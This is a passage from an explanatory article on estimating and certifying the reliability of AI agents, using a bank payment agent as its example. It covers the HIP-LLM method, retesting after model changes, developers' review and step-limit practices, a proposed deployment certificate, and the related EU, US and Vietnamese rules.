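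As with pass^k, raising this rate to the power n gives the chance of completing the next n independent tasks without a failure.

HIP-LLM starts with a range of reasonable beliefs about the success rates, set by the assessor, and updates them with the test results. The assessor might believe, for example, that the expected rate in a domain lies between 80% and 90%. The estimate for each type also uses results from related types in its domain, which helps when the type has few runs. The method produces a range of estimates, which is wider when the estimates depend more on the starting beliefs.

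In one experiment, GPT-4o answered 91% of yes-or-no reading questions correctly but 55% of school reading questions. By the formula, its reliability is 87% if the school questions make up a tenth of its work and 59% if they make up nine-tenths. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% and 84%, so the same change in the mix of questions would lower its reliability only from 89% to 85%. The 55% may be an error, because the researchers elsewhere rank GPT-4o second of four models on the school questions.

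Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also ran a simulation with a known true reliability of 58.6%. When they used dataset sizes in place of the real task mix, HIP-LLM's central estimates ranged from 57.1% to 57.5%. With the correct mix, they ranged from 57.4% to 58.2%. The correct mix improved a much simpler method's estimate by a similar amount, from 57.3% to 57.8%. In this test, knowing the task mix helped more than using the more elaborate method.

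Developers can estimate the mix of requests by sorting logged ones into types, counting them and updating the counts regularly. A bank whose staff already pay suppliers has such records before it deploys the agent, although people may send different requests once they know an agent will read them.

HIP-LLM assumes that each task starts afresh, which is often untrue of agents that keep a memory or take several dependent steps. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues suggest treating a whole session as one trial. For the payment agent, a trial would run from reading a request to recording the payment. If the agent remembers earlier requests, even these trials may not be independent.

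### Testing again after a change

A new model may fail on different requests, so the bank has to restart the count instead of adding to the old model's 2,995 runs. A new scaffold can have the same effect by changing what the model sees or how often it retries. A new identity service mainly affects the second stage, but the bank should also repeat some whole runs in case the later stages misread its output.

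Hsu and colleagues propose that each Profile list which changes cancel it, which require partial retesting and which have no effect. A new use case, a riskier class of action or the removal of an important control would normally cancel it. So would a change of model or scaffold that could alter the behavior the bank tested. Their two sample Profiles expire after a month even if nothing changes. They also leave open which changes need a full retest and which need a partial one.

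Upgrading the model can make an agent worse. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues found in their interviews that new models could break existing workflows. One team kept older models running alongside the new ones for this reason.

Adding a second agent to check payments also requires testing. Pan, Hong and Xie warn that agents built on the same model tend to fail together, so the second agent might catch almost nothing the first one missed.

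### What developers do in practice

Few developers test this formally. In the 2025 interviews by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, five teams had built their own benchmarks. A common approach was to start with questions and known answers, collect real interactions, and have experts help expand the set. The other teams had no benchmark and relied on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons between versions.

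In the survey, 74% of systems relied on people to check the output, but this figure came from only 31 respondents, so its 95% interval runs from 57% to 86%. About half of the systems used a language model as a judge. Every interviewed team that used such a judge also had people review some of the output, for example the cases where the judge had low confidence and a random sample of the rest.

This is partly because many results are hard to check quickly. A coding team can run its tests immediately, but developers of an insurance agent may not learn of a mistake until a claim loses money or a patient's approval comes late.

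Developers also limited what their agents could do. In the survey, 47% of agents took fewer than five steps before a person intervened. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams fixed the sequence of steps in advance. Only one let its agent explore freely, and it did so in an isolated environment. Other teams gave agents read-only access or required approval at critical steps.

Many of these agents would probably fall at T2 or below. Their reliability then depends partly on how carefully people review the work, which the study did not measure. The researchers recruited participants mostly through their own professional networks and warn against treating the percentages as estimates for all agents. The data are also a year old, and developers may now give more capable agents more freedom.

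### A proposal for certifying agents

In *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, Tuan and Sanyal (2026) propose a certificate that would decide whether a company may deploy an agent. Software would approve an agent that passes at least 95% of its test scenarios, require a person to review one that passes between 80% and 95%, and block one that passes fewer. Any change to the agent's code, its model or the rules behind the tests would cancel the certificate.

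The scenarios come from an ontology, a structured description of an industry's roles, regulations and performance measures. For instance, given a rule that banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, a language model would write cases just above and just below the limit.

Tuan and Sanyal compared this way of writing tests with three others across finance, insurance and healthcare in the United States and Vietnam. The pilot produced 1,800 scenarios, which a language model checked against 125 legal requirements. The results for the four methods were:

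| Source of the scenarios | Legal requirements covered | Planted faults detected when run |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's role and industry only | 41% | 48% |
| Invented users with different personalities | 33% | 53% |
| Passages of text from the ontology | 45% | 57% |
| Full ontology | 48% | 40% |

The full ontology covered significantly more requirements than the invented users did, and it did so again when two other models wrote the scenarios. Its lead over the other two methods could be due to chance. It was no better at finding faults, and its coverage of 48% was far below the 95% that Tuan and Sanyal would require for a certificate. No agent in the pilot reached the 95% pass rate either.

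The same Claude model wrote and judged the scenarios in the main experiment. Tuan founded the company whose platform the study evaluates. The researchers acknowledge that one author designed the ontology and the checklist of legal requirements. Independent experts have not yet checked the list.

A dangerous payment agent could also earn a certificate based on an average. An agent that passed 96% of scenarios would qualify even if it made an unauthorized payment in each of the other 4%. Hsu and colleagues' floors would prevent this. The number of scenarios also matters, since 29 passes out of 30 would earn approval but are consistent with a true pass rate as low as 83%.

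The most persuasive evidence for such testing comes from a single example at a Vietnamese bank. Tuan and Sanyal ran an agent that screened new customers alongside the bank's normal process. It handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list. Their tests exposed the cause, a faulty rule that dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. Accented names would also be a sensible variation for the payment agent's third stage.

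### Legal duties to test

Since August 2, 2025, *Article 55* of the EU AI Act has required providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to carry out and document adversarial testing of those models. Systemic risk here means the risk that the most capable models could cause serious harm across the EU market. The duty does not fall on a bank that merely uses such a model in an agent, and a test of the model alone would not cover the bank's payment tool or spending limit.

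The Act has separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring as one such use. These rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. According to TechTarget's *EU AI Act compliance deadline is here* (2026), they will apply to stand-alone systems from December 2, 2027, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2028.

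US federal banking agencies left generative and agentic AI out of their April 2026 guidance on managing model risk. Hsu and colleagues note that this gives banks more freedom but leaves them without clear expectations from their supervisors, a gap the Profile is meant to help fill. Vietnam classifies AI in banking and insurance as high-risk, and Tuan and Sanyal report that companies there have until September 2027 to comply.
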